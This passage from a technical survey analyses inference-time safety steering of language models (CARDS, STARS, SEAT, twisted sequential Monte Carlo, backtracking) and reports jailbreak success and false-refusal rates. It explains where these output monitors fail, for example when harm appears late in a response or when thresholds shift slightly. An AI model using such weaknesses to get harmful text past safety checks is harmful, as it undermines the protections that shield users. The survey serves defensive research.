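where $\tau_t$ is the reward threshold and $\beta$, set to 0.7, controls how much tolerance there is for low scores. CARDS always accepts a segment at or above the threshold. If the score is 0.7 too low, the chance is 37%, and if it is 2.1 too low, 5%. After a rejection, the base model draws a new segment from the same point.

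The reward threshold rises linearly with the length of the response, because longer prefixes tend to get higher rewards. It starts halfway between the reward for the prompt alone and the final goal. If the prompt scores 4.5 and the goal is 8.5, the threshold is 6.5 at the start, 7.5 after 64 tokens, and 8.5 at the limit of 128. This high start makes early segments harder to pass. Li and colleagues justify it by saying that early text strongly influences the rest of the response.

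### Do complete segments solve the scoring problem?

CARDS uses an ordinary reward model trained on finished responses. Li and colleagues argue that such a model stays accurate on partial text if the text ends at a natural boundary, and that its score there approximates the value. On HH-RLHF, the reward model judged preferences more accurately on prefixes cut by entropy than on prefixes of fixed length, and its scores on the entropy-cut prefixes correlated more strongly with the rewards of the full responses.

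This supports a narrower claim than the one about values. A reward model may well misjudge half a sentence because it looks broken, and cutting at boundaries removes that error. But a complete, harmless paragraph is no better than an incomplete one for predicting a synthesis route two paragraphs later. The correlation also grows with prefix length, as expected, since a longer prefix makes up more of the text that the final score covers.

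The entropy rule seems to matter more for speed than for quality. When Li and colleagues split the text at full stops instead, the average reward was higher (13.44 versus 12.17), but the base model generated 880 tokens per response rather than 568.

### What CARDS gained

CARDS was about three to five times as fast as best-of-N with 20 drafts. In the table, a model call is one pass through the base model or the reward model. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

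| Base model | Method | Model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses | AdvBench (%) | SafeRLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Unsteered | – | – | 100 | 96 |
| LLaMA-7B | Best-of-N | 2,580 | 235 | 95 | 93 |
| LLaMA-7B | ARGS | 5,248 | 239 | 96 | 94 |
| LLaMA-7B | CARDS | 873 | 76 | 93 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | Unsteered | – | – | 71 | 85 |
| Mistral-7B | Best-of-N | 2,580 | 237 | 67 | 88 |
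| Mistral-7B | ARGS | 5,248 | 244 | 67 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | CARDS | 576 | 48 | 63 | 82 |

The safety gains are small for every method, including best-of-N, which scores finished text. If one LLaMA draft in ten had been safe for each request, and the reward model had always picked a safe draft when there was one, best-of-20 would have failed only 12% of the time instead of 95%. So either the model almost never refused, or the reward model scored answers that complied higher than refusals. In the second case, waiting for the full text doesn't help, because the reward model would still favor harmful answers.

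Some of the improvement in reward also seems specific to the reward model used for steering. With Mistral, CARDS raised the average score from that reward model from 5.05 to 12.49, but raised the score from a different reward model only from 6.05 to 6.14. The two reward models use different scales, so these gains aren't directly comparable. GPT-4's rating also rose, from 7.05 to 7.65 out of 10. A 2026 comparison by Einbinder and colleagues found that CARDS intervened more often than their own filter, and that this made already safe responses worse.

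### STARS: blocks of fixed length

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) keeps the acceptance rule and the rising threshold but drops the entropy calculation. Every segment is 32 tokens long, so a 128-token response has four. The base model may draw up to 20 candidates for each segment. If none passes, the software accepts one regardless of its score.

The STARS paper describes its scorer as a process reward model, but the safety tests used a general-purpose reward model with 0.3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 compared each STARS response with one from ordinary decoding and chose the less harmful of the two. Across six models, STARS won 63% to 73% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 53% to 76% on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. Best-of-N, with about ten drafts to match the computing budget, was always within about 3 percentage points of STARS, which is close to the noise expected from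 300 prompts. On adversarial prompts from HH-RLHF, STARS was ahead for two of the six models.

Fixed blocks therefore did about as well as judging complete drafts, but the responses were short and the harm appears early in the published examples. The unsteered model began with step one when asked how to sell fake event tickets, and its first sentence introduced an explanation of how lock picking works when it was asked about picking locks to steal. The first block is enough to reject both responses, so such examples can't show what happens when the first three blocks look fine.

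### SEAT: a running measure of risk

SEAT, the method that Tan and colleagues presented in 2026, also steers during generation, but it refuses when the risk gets too high instead of redrawing a segment. It runs four drafts, called branches, in parallel. At each step, a safety model scores all the likely next tokens of a branch in one pass, and SEAT adds up the probability of each token times its estimated chance of being unsafe. This sum $U_t$ feeds into a moving average:

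$$R_t=0.8\,R_{t-1}+0.2\,U_t.$$

SEAT converts $R_t$ into a safety score that also depends on how the branch compares with the others. If all four branches fall below 0.75 at the same step, SEAT stops and refuses. Otherwise it returns the branch with the highest final score.

Tan and colleagues call this risk accumulation over the sequence, but the last ten tokens carry 89% of the average's weight. This is partly an advantage for late harm, since a long harmless opening can't dilute a later rise in risk. However, weak warning signs from earlier paragraphs have almost no effect on SEAT's current average.

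The smoothing is meant to prevent a single alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about Linux processes, from triggering a refusal. On Vicuna-7B, four kinds of attack succeeded in 0% to 6% of cases with SEAT, compared with 84% to 100% for a single unsteered draft. SEAT also refused 3% and 9% of the harmless questions in two datasets of questions that sound dangerous. On Llama 2, the rates were 10% and 26%.

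These results depend heavily on the safety threshold. On Vicuna, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 16%, and raising it to 0.80 increased wrong refusals from 3% to 25%. A single branch resisted attacks as well as four did. The paper's text describes the branches as random samples, but in its algorithm each branch appends the candidate with the highest safety score, which, taken literally, would make all four identical.

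Tan and colleagues also offer a proof that smoothing gives a tighter upper bound on successful attacks than judging single tokens. The proof assumes that the expected risk is higher for a harmful request than for a benign one at every step. Responses that turn harmful late violate this assumption, because their openings can look as safe as any other text. The bound is also uninformative at the settings they used. With a 5% limit on false refusals and the average risk of 0.43 they measured on harmless prompts, the threshold in the proof would be at least 1.2. The risk cannot exceed 1, so a monitor with that threshold would never refuse.

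### When the accepted text already leads to harm

CARDS and STARS never delete an accepted segment. If the accepted text already leads to harm, they can only redraw what follows, and the base model may rarely write a safe ending from there.

Suppose a response has four blocks, as in STARS. Half of the possible openings lead into an explanation that looks harmless for three blocks, but the fourth block gives a dangerous recipe 99% of the time. The other half lead to a safe ending 99% of the time. The scorer rates the first three blocks as harmless in both cases but scores the finished response correctly.

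Half of all responses are safe, so rejection sampling on full responses needs two drafts on average, or eight blocks. The segment method accepts the first three blocks immediately. Half of these openings are dangerous, and after a dangerous opening only one in a hundred candidates for the last block is safe. With a limit of 20 candidates, all 20 are harmful in 82% of these cases. Overall, 41% of the segment method's responses are harmful, and it generates 12.6 blocks on average. In this case, redrawing segments is less safe than starting over and requires more blocks.

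CARDS has no such limit in its published algorithm, but its acceptance rule has a similar effect. If harmful endings score 3 points below the threshold, each has a 1.4% chance of acceptance. At that rate, when only one ending in a hundred is safe, CARDS accepts a harmful ending before a safe one 58% of the time.

If the method instead had no limit on redraws and accepted only safe endings, it would eventually find one. But half of its responses would still begin with the dangerous opening, compared with 1% under the target distribution, and many would be odd texts that build up to a recipe and then don't give it. In practice, CARDS and STARS may be unable to find a safe ending, because they draw only from the 40 most probable tokens, which, as with ARGS, may not include any that lead to a refusal. And no ending can make the response safe if the scorer has already accepted a harmful sentence.

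If the harm is instead undecided until the last block, so that every earlier prefix has a value of 0.5, redrawing that block takes two attempts on average. The whole response then requires generating an average of five blocks, compared with eight for full rejection sampling, and the output follows the target distribution. Segment sampling therefore works well when harm depends on a late random choice, but badly when earlier text implied the harm and the scorer missed it.

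It is unclear how often real responses get stuck in this way. The closest evidence would be how often STARS applied its rule of accepting a block after 20 candidates, but Quamar and colleagues do not report this. Rollouts from the text before such a block would show whether the error lay in an earlier block. A system that detects this can refuse, as SEAT does, start again from the prompt and lose the savings, or go back to an earlier token and continue from there, as backtracking methods do.

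## Keeping many drafts and resampling them: twisted sequential Monte Carlo

CARDS and STARS continue a single draft, so an early segment that leads to harm affects everything after it. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead writes several drafts, called particles, in parallel. At intervals it drops particles with low weights and copies those with high weights, and each copy continues independently.

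### Weighting finished drafts

SMC builds on importance sampling, a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. The software draws $N$ complete responses from a distribution $q$ that it can sample, called the proposal, and gives each one a weight:

$$w(y_{1:T})=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid x)\,r(x,y_{1:T})}{q(y_{1:T}\mid x)}.$$

It then picks one response with probability proportional to its weight. Dividing by $q$ corrects for how often the proposal writes each response. If the proposal writes a safe response twice as often as the base model does, that response gets half the weight. The average weight is an estimate of $V_0$, the divisor in the target distribution.

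If the base model is the proposal, each draft's weight is its full-text score. With a safe/unsafe score, the software picks a safe draft at random, exactly as best-of-N does when it breaks ties at random. If the proposal is the target distribution, every weight equals $V_0$, so one draft is enough.

### Weighting drafts as they grow

Importance sampling finishes every draft before weighting it. SMC can weight a draft after each token, but for that it needs a target distribution for prefixes of each length. Zhao and colleagues define these intermediate targets by reweighting the base model's prefixes with a positive prefix score $\psi_t$, called a twist function:

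$$\pi_t(y_{1:t})\propto p(y_{1:t}\mid x)\,\psi_t(y_{1:t}).$$

At the end of the response, the full-text score takes the place of the twist. After each new token, a particle gets the incremental weight

$$w_t=\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})},$$

where the twist before the first token is 1. If the base model proposes the tokens, the first fraction is 1 and the weight is simply the change in the twist. A particle whose twist rises from 0.6 to 0.9 gets a weight of 1.5, and one whose twist falls from 0.6 to 0.3 gets 0.5.

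In the resampling step, the software draws $N$ particles with replacement from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If those two particles are in a group of four and the other two have weights of 1, the first two get 1.5 and 0.5 copies on average. After resampling, all weights are equal again.

Resampling also removes particles by chance. With ten equally weighted particles, each has a 35% chance of getting no copy. Many versions of SMC therefore let the weights multiply over several tokens and resample only when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a limit:

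$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the weight of particle $i$ divided by the sum of all weights. Ten equal weights give an ESS of 10. If one particle has a weight of 10 and the other nine have weights of 1, the ESS is 3.3.

### The best twist and the last weight

Zhao and colleagues show that the optimal twist is proportional to the expected score of the full text when the base model finishes the response. For a safe/unsafe score, this expected score is the value $V_t$. With this twist, the intermediate target at each length matches the distribution of openings of that length among responses drawn from the final target.

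Real twists are only estimates, and the last weight corrects for them. If the base model proposes the tokens, that weight is

$$w_T=\frac{r(x,y_{1:T})}{\psi_{T-1}(y_{1:T-1})}.$$

The last weight is the true score $r$ divided by the previous twist. Without resampling, all the twists cancel when the weights are multiplied together, which leaves only $r$. With resampling, the twists affect which particles survive, and the last weight corrects for this among the survivors. A safe particle with a previous twist of 0.9 gets a last weight of 1.11, while a safe particle with a previous twist of 0.2 gets 5. A harmful particle gets 0, whatever its previous twist was.

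This makes SMC more tolerant of early scoring errors than the pruning in Speculative Rejection. In the earlier example, 16 of the 64 drafts were safe, but they scored lower at first and the first cut removed them all. Suppose a twist rates the safe drafts at 0.2 and the harmful ones at 0.8. After one round of resampling, about five of the 64 particles are still safe on average, and the chance that none is left is 0.6%. If any are left, the last weight ensures that the software returns one of them.

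### What is unbiased and what is not

SMC estimates $V_0$ by averaging the particles' weights at each step and multiplying the averages. With resampling after every token, the estimate is

$$\hat V_0=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_t^{(i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and any positive twist, provided the proposal can produce every response that the target allows.

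The response that SMC returns has no such guarantee. For example, with a single particle and the base model as the proposal, the estimate of $V_0$ is that particle's full-text score, which is correct on average. But the returned response is an ordinary sample from the base model, with no steering.

A misleading twist can make matters worse than that. Suppose opening A always leads to a safe ending and opening B always leads to harm, the base model writes each half the time, and the twist wrongly rates A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. With two particles and one round of resampling after the opening, the possible results are:

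| Estimate of $V_0$ | Share of runs (%) | Safe particle left at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5 | No |
| 1 | 25 | Yes |
| 2.5 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The estimates average 0.5, which is correct, but no single run produces that value and some give a "probability" above 1. Both particles end in harm in 65.5% of runs, whereas drawing two complete responses and keeping a safe one would fail only 25% of the time.

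With 64 particles, the chance that no safe particle survives falls to about 0.3%, even with the same twist. In general, the distribution of the returned response approaches the target as the number of particles grows. Zhu and Lu prove that a single guided draft can't get arbitrarily close to the target unless the prefix score is perfect.

If every particle ends in harm and the judge detects it in each one, all the final weights are 0. The system can then refuse or start again, as with Speculative Rejection.

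### How a bad twist reduces diversity

A twist that gives every prefix the same score does little damage if the software resamples only when the ESS is low, because all weights stay equal until the end and the method reduces to best-of-N. An overconfident twist is more dangerous because it gives most of the weight to a few particles before the text contains enough information to justify it.

In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 1,000-token partial solutions to mathematics problems and compared a process reward model's scores with the share of rollouts that reached the correct answer. The scores were consistently too high. Early in the solutions, the resampling weights also varied widely, so few particles survived. Runs with a higher effective sample size (ESS) tended to solve more problems,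 though this correlation alone doesn't prove that the lost particles caused the failures.

Their remedy makes the weights more equal whenever the ESS is low during the first half of generation. On MATH500 problems, this raised accuracy from 60% to 66% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 71% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each test had only 128 problems, so either gain could be due to chance, but the paper reports larger gains on harder problems. When harm appears late in the text, more equal early weights would keep more of the safe particles that start with low scores, but also more of the particles that later become harmful.

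Their sampler also differs from twisted SMC in that it resamples in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$ without dividing by the previous score, so a high score counts again in every round. If one particle keeps scoring 0.9 and another 0.8, the first is favored by a factor of 1.11 after one round and 2.7 after ten. A long harmless opening can therefore give a particle an advantage that a late warning must offset. In twisted SMC, the old scores cancel, so this advantage doesn't build up.

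Drafts also become less diverse even without scoring errors, because copies share their openings. With 16 equally weighted drafts, all of them descend from the same draft after roughly 30 rounds of resampling. If the software resamples after every token, all 16 share an opening after a few sentences. Further resampling can't replace that opening if it leads to harm.

The ESS doesn't reveal this because resampling makes all weights equal, so 16 copies of the same text have an ESS of 16. If the twist misses the coming harm in every particle, the ESS also stays high until the judge scores the endings, which is too late to change the openings.

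### Building the twist into the proposal

So far the base model has written the text and the weights have corrected it afterwards. The twist can also influence which token comes next. Zhao and colleagues prove that the next weight varies least if the software draws tokens with probability

$$q(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\propto p(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t}).$$

FUDGE uses the same rule with its classifier as the twist. SMC adds a weight, which is now

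$$w_t=\frac{\sum_v p(v\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\psi_t(y_{1:t-1},v)}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})}.$$

This weight does not depend on which token the software draws. If the twist is the exact value, the first weight is $V_0$ for every particle, and the averaging rule makes every later weight 1. All particles then stay equally weighted and each is an exact sample from the target, so resampling is unnecessary.

With an imperfect twist, the weights differ from 1 where the twist breaks the averaging rule. In the earlier two-token example, the next values average 0.9. If the twist had assigned the prefix only 0.75 one token earlier, the weight would be 1.2, which corrects for the low value. If it had assigned 1, the weight would be 0.9.

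This proposal requires a twist for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues compute them all in one pass with a small three-layer network on top of the base model. Scoring every possible last token with a separate judge would take much more compute, so they draw the last token using a learned approximation of the full-text score. They then correct for the approximation by using the real score in the last weight.

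### Contrastive twist learning

FUDGE learns by predicting the label of the finished response from each prefix. Zhao and colleagues propose a different way to train the twist, contrastive twist learning. It makes the intermediate targets as close as possible to the true distribution of target openings at every length, by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(y_{1:t})\,\|\,\pi_t(y_{1:t})\big).$$

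Each training update raises the twist for openings of target responses and lowers it for openings drawn from the current intermediate targets. When the two distributions match, these changes cancel on average.

Rejection sampling can supply the target responses if they are common enough. If they are rare, the software generates particles with the current twist and weights the finished texts by the true full-text score. Every prefix of a finished response then serves as a training example.

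The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence determines which errors it penalizes most. If an opening should have a probability of 20% but the twist reduces it to 0.2%, the divergence is 0.74. The reverse error, raising an opening from 0.2% to 20%, gives only 0.21. Training therefore most strongly discourages ruling out openings that the target contains. Zhao and colleagues chose this order hoping that a poorly trained twist would not remove partial texts that would have turned out well.

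Tolerating overrated openings suits a method with many particles. An overrated opening wastes some of them, but drafts with harmful endings can still be rejected at the final weighting, whereas a safe opening can't be recovered once resampling has dropped all its copies. The same tolerance is risky for a steering method with only one draft, because that draft may have an overrated opening.

### The toxic-story experiment

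To test the method, Zhao and colleagues made TinyStories, a language model with 33 million parameters, write toxic stories that all started with "Once upon a time, there was a". In the first test, a story counted only if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Finding such stories by rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

They checked the samplers by estimating $\ln V_0$, where $V_0$ is now the probability of a sufficiently toxic story. The logarithm of SMC's unbiased estimate is too low on average. Placing one exact target sample among the particles and protecting it from removal gives an estimate that is too high on average. The gap between the two estimates limits how far the distribution of returned stories can be from the target.

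Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal usually found no story that met the threshold. Adding resampling with the learned twist eventually gave accurate results, but only with many particles. Using the twist in the proposal gave accurate results with orders of magnitude fewer particles. **Once the twist was in the proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt.** This would be expected if the learned twist nearly satisfied the averaging rule, because the weights would then be almost equal.

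The second test used an easier target, which multiplies each story's base-model probability by the classifier's probability that the story is toxic. It compared several ways of training the proposal:

| Training method | KL(proposal ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Enforcing the averaging rule | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |
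| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

The first measure is high when the proposal produces text that is rare under the target, and the second is high when the proposal misses text that the target contains. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish openings of target text from openings of base-model text. DPG and PPO train the proposal directly, without a separate twist.

Contrastive learning clearly did better than FUDGE and about as well as DPG. FUDGE may have done worse because it learns from ordinary base-model text, in which toxic stories are rare. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-2 write one-star reviews, the gap between contrastive learning and FUDGE was much smaller, with figures of 0.55 and 0.47 for contrastive learning against 1.01 and 0.77 for FUDGE. In a third test, where the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given continuation, DPG did better than every twist.

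### When the target is very rare

*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) used the same model and classifier but made the story task harder by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so that only highly toxic stories kept much weight. Rejection sampling then accepted 0.06% of stories, compared with 0.99% under the original probability.

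Contrastive learning did not work well on this target, with a divergence of 7.97 from the target to the twisted proposal. Kim and colleagues then retrained the base model on the stories SMC had produced, trained a new twist for it, and repeated the process. The divergence fell to 7.03 after the first round and 7.02 after the second, and the stories became more toxic.

The target only reweights the unsteered model's stories by a score of at most 1, so that model's divergence can't exceed $-\ln 0.0006\approx 7.4$. The average toxicity of target stories, 0.913, lowers this limit to about 6.5. If the published figures are comparable, all three proposals covered the target less well than the unsteered model, even though they produced toxic stories more often. The proposals probably concentrated on a few kinds of toxic story and missed many others.

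This problem should be mild for most prompts, because safe responses are common. It becomes relevant when an attack makes nearly all responses harmful, which leaves very few safe examples for training the twist.

### A method without training

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) avoids training a twist. Its method keeps 16 particles and extends each by a block of text at a time, 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics and science. It weights the particles using a reward for the text so far and resamples when the ESS gets too low.

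Unlike twists, these prefix rewards are part of the target, so they don't cancel at the end. A particle with high early rewards keeps that advantage even if the finished text is bad, unless the later rewards are low enough to outweigh it. An operator who cares only about the finished response would need to set all prefix rewards to 1 and apply the real score at the end.

After resampling, the method uses rejuvenation moves to try to restore diversity. It rewrites the last block of each copied particle that has a low reward, and draws two rollouts from both the old and the new version. A Metropolis–Hastings test compares the versions by their base-model probabilities, rewards and rollouts. The test always accepts the new version if the comparison favours it, and sometimes accepts it even if not, to keep the search from getting stuck.

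The rollouts estimate the optimal twist directly. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that exact lookahead predicts a particle's final weight with the smallest possible squared error. For a safe/unsafe score that applies only at the end, they show that ignoring the future adds $(1-V_t)^2$ to this minimum, while using $M$ rollouts adds $V_t(1-V_t)/M$. When $V_t = 0.1$, ignoring the future adds 0.81 and two rollouts add 0.045. When $V_t = 0.9$, the figures are 0.01 and 0.045. Two rollouts reduce the error only when $V_t$ is below two thirds, so they help once harm is likely but mostly add noise while it is improbable.

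The method would also need changes to catch late harm. It runs rollouts only for copied particles with low rewards, so a draft that looks good so far never gets one. Its rollouts cover a fixed number of blocks, so harm beyond that point would not affect the result.

The published tests cover mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA), but not safety. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

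| Base model | Test | Unsteered | Best-of-N | SMC with prefix rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 60.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 41.5 | 43.3 | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 33.3 | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.4 |

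The full method scored 4 to 15 points higher than SMC with prefix rewards alone. Since it adds both lookahead and rejuvenation, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The full method also benefited more from extra computation. On 82 programming tasks, SMC with prefix rewards levelled off at 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. But the reward for code included running unit tests, which probably gives much more reliable information about unfinished code than a safety classifier gives about a partial response.

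### Evidence on preventing harm

No published experiment appears to have tested whether twisted SMC reduces harm in long responses. The toxic-story experiment sampled harmful text to study rare behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing one sign turns a method for generating harmless text into one for generating harmful text, and vice versa.

A rise in risk affects the sampler much more when the task is to find harm than when it is to avoid it. Suppose the risk of a harmful ending rises from 1% to 10% during a response. The ideal twist for finding harm rises tenfold, so SMC makes many copies of that particle. The ideal twist for avoiding harm falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, so SMC usually keeps the particle. This is correct, since nine in ten of its continuations are still safe, but it means that a sampler for preventing harm does little until the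 risk is high. Success at finding toxic stories therefore doesn't show that a sampler used to prevent harm would react in time.

Other recent tests also steer models towards toxic text. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) applies SMC to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The unsteered model produced toxic text 0.8% of the time, and proposals closer to the optimal one raised toxicity more. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) use similar tasks. The texts in the first two papers were only 100 tokens long, and none of these models has a prefix in the usual sense.

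A test in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) comes closer in length, with 1,000-token continuations from GPT-2 Large. The goal was to make them less toxic, using a lookahead of 128 steps. A warning could therefore still come at most 128 tokens ahead, about an eighth of the text.

Learned proposals can also help prevent harm through training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, which uses a form of contrastive twist learning to train a proposal that finds the model's low-reward responses, then trains the model to make those responses less probable. In a small test where the exact probabilities could be calculated, RePULSe kept lowering the chance of offensive words after ordinary reinforcement learning had levelled off, with almost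 no reduction in average reward. The outputs in that test were at most two tokens long, so it could not include harm that appears late in a response.

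## How small errors accumulate, and backtracking as a remedy

Keeping many drafts is one protection against wrong value estimates. Another is to keep a single draft and let the software delete tokens from it. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi and colleagues show how nearly correct estimates can steer a long response badly, and propose a deletion method that corrects for this.

### Sampling token by token with estimates

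The FUDGE rule, the simplest way to use a value estimate $\hat V$, draws each token with probability proportional to $p\,\hat V$. With exact values, this samples from the target distribution, because each token's probability is its base probability times $V_t/V_{t-1}$. Multiplying these ratios over a whole response cancels every value except the first and the last.

The estimate at a prefix, $\hat V_t$, usually differs from $S_t$, the average estimate one token later, so the two don't cancel. As with PARGS, each prefix then multiplies the response's probability by an extra factor, here $\hat V_t/S_t$. A single factor of 1.05 changes the probability little, but a hundred of them multiply it by about 131.

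If the estimates obey the averaging rule, all the factors equal 1, even if the estimates are wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is also within a factor $\kappa$ of the exact value, the total variation distance from the target is at most $\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}$, however long the response is. For $\kappa=1.1$, this bound is 0.44. Errors therefore grow with length only when neighbouring estimates are inconsistent with each other.

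One way to get consistent estimates is to compute them from the token probabilities of a fine-tuned model. Sampling token by token then reproduces that model's output. A separate network trained to predict final scores is not guaranteed to give consistent estimates.

### A small bias towards one token

The first counterexample uses a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, which the base model draws with equal probability. A response is acceptable if it contains no c. The exact value of a prefix without c is $(2/3)^{T-t}$, because each of the $T-t$ remaining tokens has a 2/3 chance of not being c. The estimator returns this value, but multiplies it by $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest token is a.

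Any prefix containing c still gets an estimate of 0, so the sampler never writes c. It picks a from the other two tokens with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that probability is 52.4%.

In 100 tokens, this bias adds only 2.4 a's on average, while chance makes the count vary by about 5. In 10,000 tokens, it adds 238, while chance variation is 50. The bias grows in proportion to the length and the chance variation with its square root, so their ratio also grows with the square root of the length. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ until it nears its maximum of 1.

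Larger errors make some acceptable responses much too rare. With $\varepsilon=1$, a 100-token response with equal numbers of a and b appears about 1/360 as often as it should.

Every response in this example is acceptable, so the accumulated error causes no harm, but it changes which response the user gets. If a safety estimator slightly overrated disclaimers, for instance, long responses would contain too many of them even though each choice looked almost right.

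### An estimate that arrives one token late

In the second counterexample, the tokens are 0 and 1, and the base model generates each with probability 1/2. The target weights a response by $e^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of 1s it contains, so each token is 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or about 73%, under the target.

The estimator returns the exact value of the prefix without its latest token. This estimate is too high by a factor of 1.86 when that token is 0 and too low by a factor of 1.46 when it is 1. Both candidates for the next token therefore get the same estimate, so the steering has no effect and the sampler draws 0 and 1 equally often, as the base model does. A 100-token response contains about 50 ones instead of 73.

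A score can thus track a response closely and still be useless for steering, because steering depends on differences between candidates for the same position. The late estimate does show whether the previous token was a good choice, but a sampler that only moves forward can't use that information.

This example is much easier than most cases of late harm. The signal is exact and comes after one token, and each token affects the total separately, so one bad choice has little effect. In a response that turns harmful after several paragraphs, one early choice may determine the outcome, and the signal may come hundreds of tokens later. The errors would also be larger. If the estimator in this example left out the last ten tokens, it could be wrong by a factor of nearly 500.

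### VGB: a walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues propose value-guided backtracking (VGB), which treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The root is the empty response, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the finished responses are the leaves. Token-by-token sampling only moves from the root towards a leaf, while VGB can also move back by deleting the latest token.

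At each step, the software assigns these weights to the possible moves and picks one in proportion:

- appending token $v$: $p(v\mid x,y_{1:t})\,\hat V(y_{1:t},v)$
- deleting the latest token: $\hat V(y_{1:t})$

In the version they analyse, the software also does nothing on half of all steps, so that the walk doesn't alternate between odd and even lengths. The percentages below exclude these steps.

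With exact values, the averaging rule makes the weights for appending add up to $V_t$, which is also the weight for deleting. The software therefore deletes a token half the time, even when the response is going well. Estimates that break the rule change this balance. If the current prefix has an estimate of 0.9 but its extensions average only 0.1, the software deletes with probability 0.9.

In the second counterexample, this makes the late signal useful. VGB still appends 0 and 1 equally often, but it deletes the latest token 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% after a 1. In the first counterexample with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it appends $a$ too often but also deletes it slightly more often than $b$, 51.2% against 48.8%.

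### Why the finished responses have the right distribution

These small differences correct the errors exactly. Give each link between a prefix and a one-token extension the weight

$$p(y_{1:t+1}\mid x)\,\hat V(y_{1:t+1}).$$

From any prefix, the walk follows each link with probability proportional to that link's weight. In the long run, it crosses each link equally often in both directions, and the number of crossings is proportional to the link's weight. The time it spends at a prefix is proportional to the total weight of that prefix's links.

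A finished response links only to its parent, because nothing can follow it. If the software uses the true score there, the link has weight $p(y_{1:T}\mid x)\,r$, so the walk visits finished responses in exactly the proportions of the target distribution. If the estimate for an unfinished prefix is twice the true value, it doubles the weight both for entering that prefix from its parent and for going back. This error changes how long the walk stays in that part of the tree, but not the proportions among finished responses.

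The argument depends on the final score. If a safety judge passes some harmful responses, VGB will produce them in the same proportion to safe ones as the base model does. The idea of backtracking comes from Sinclair and Jerrum, who used a similar walk in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into almost perfectly random samples of them.

### What the guarantee requires and what it costs

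The main theorem assumes that the final score is exact and that every earlier estimate is within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the exact value. To bring the finished responses within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the target, VGB then needs about

$$T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\ln(1/\delta)$$

steps, up to a constant and further logarithms. When the software stops the walk after that many steps, it has a finished response with probability of at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$. It therefore has to repeat the run about $T$ times, which brings the total to order $T^3$. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk stay longer at finished responses would reduce this to order $T^2$. Golowich and colleagues, who show that a run of VGB can be matched to a run of a particle method, point out that particle methods need only order $T$ time because they extend their drafts in parallel.

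The number of moves grows with the square of the response length because the walk deletes tokens as often as it adds them. It needs about $T^2$ moves to get $T$ tokens ahead, or 250,000 moves for a response of 500 tokens.

Rejection sampling on finished responses needs $T/V_0$ tokens on average. Ignoring constants, VGB needs fewer tokens only when fewer than one response in $T$ is safe, or 0.2% for 500-token responses. The first counterexample clearly meets this condition, since only about one 100-token response in $4\times10^{17}$ is acceptable. If 90% of 500-token responses are safe, rejection sampling needs about 556 tokens. VGB would therefore help mainly with prompts, such as successful attacks, to which the base model almost never responds safely.

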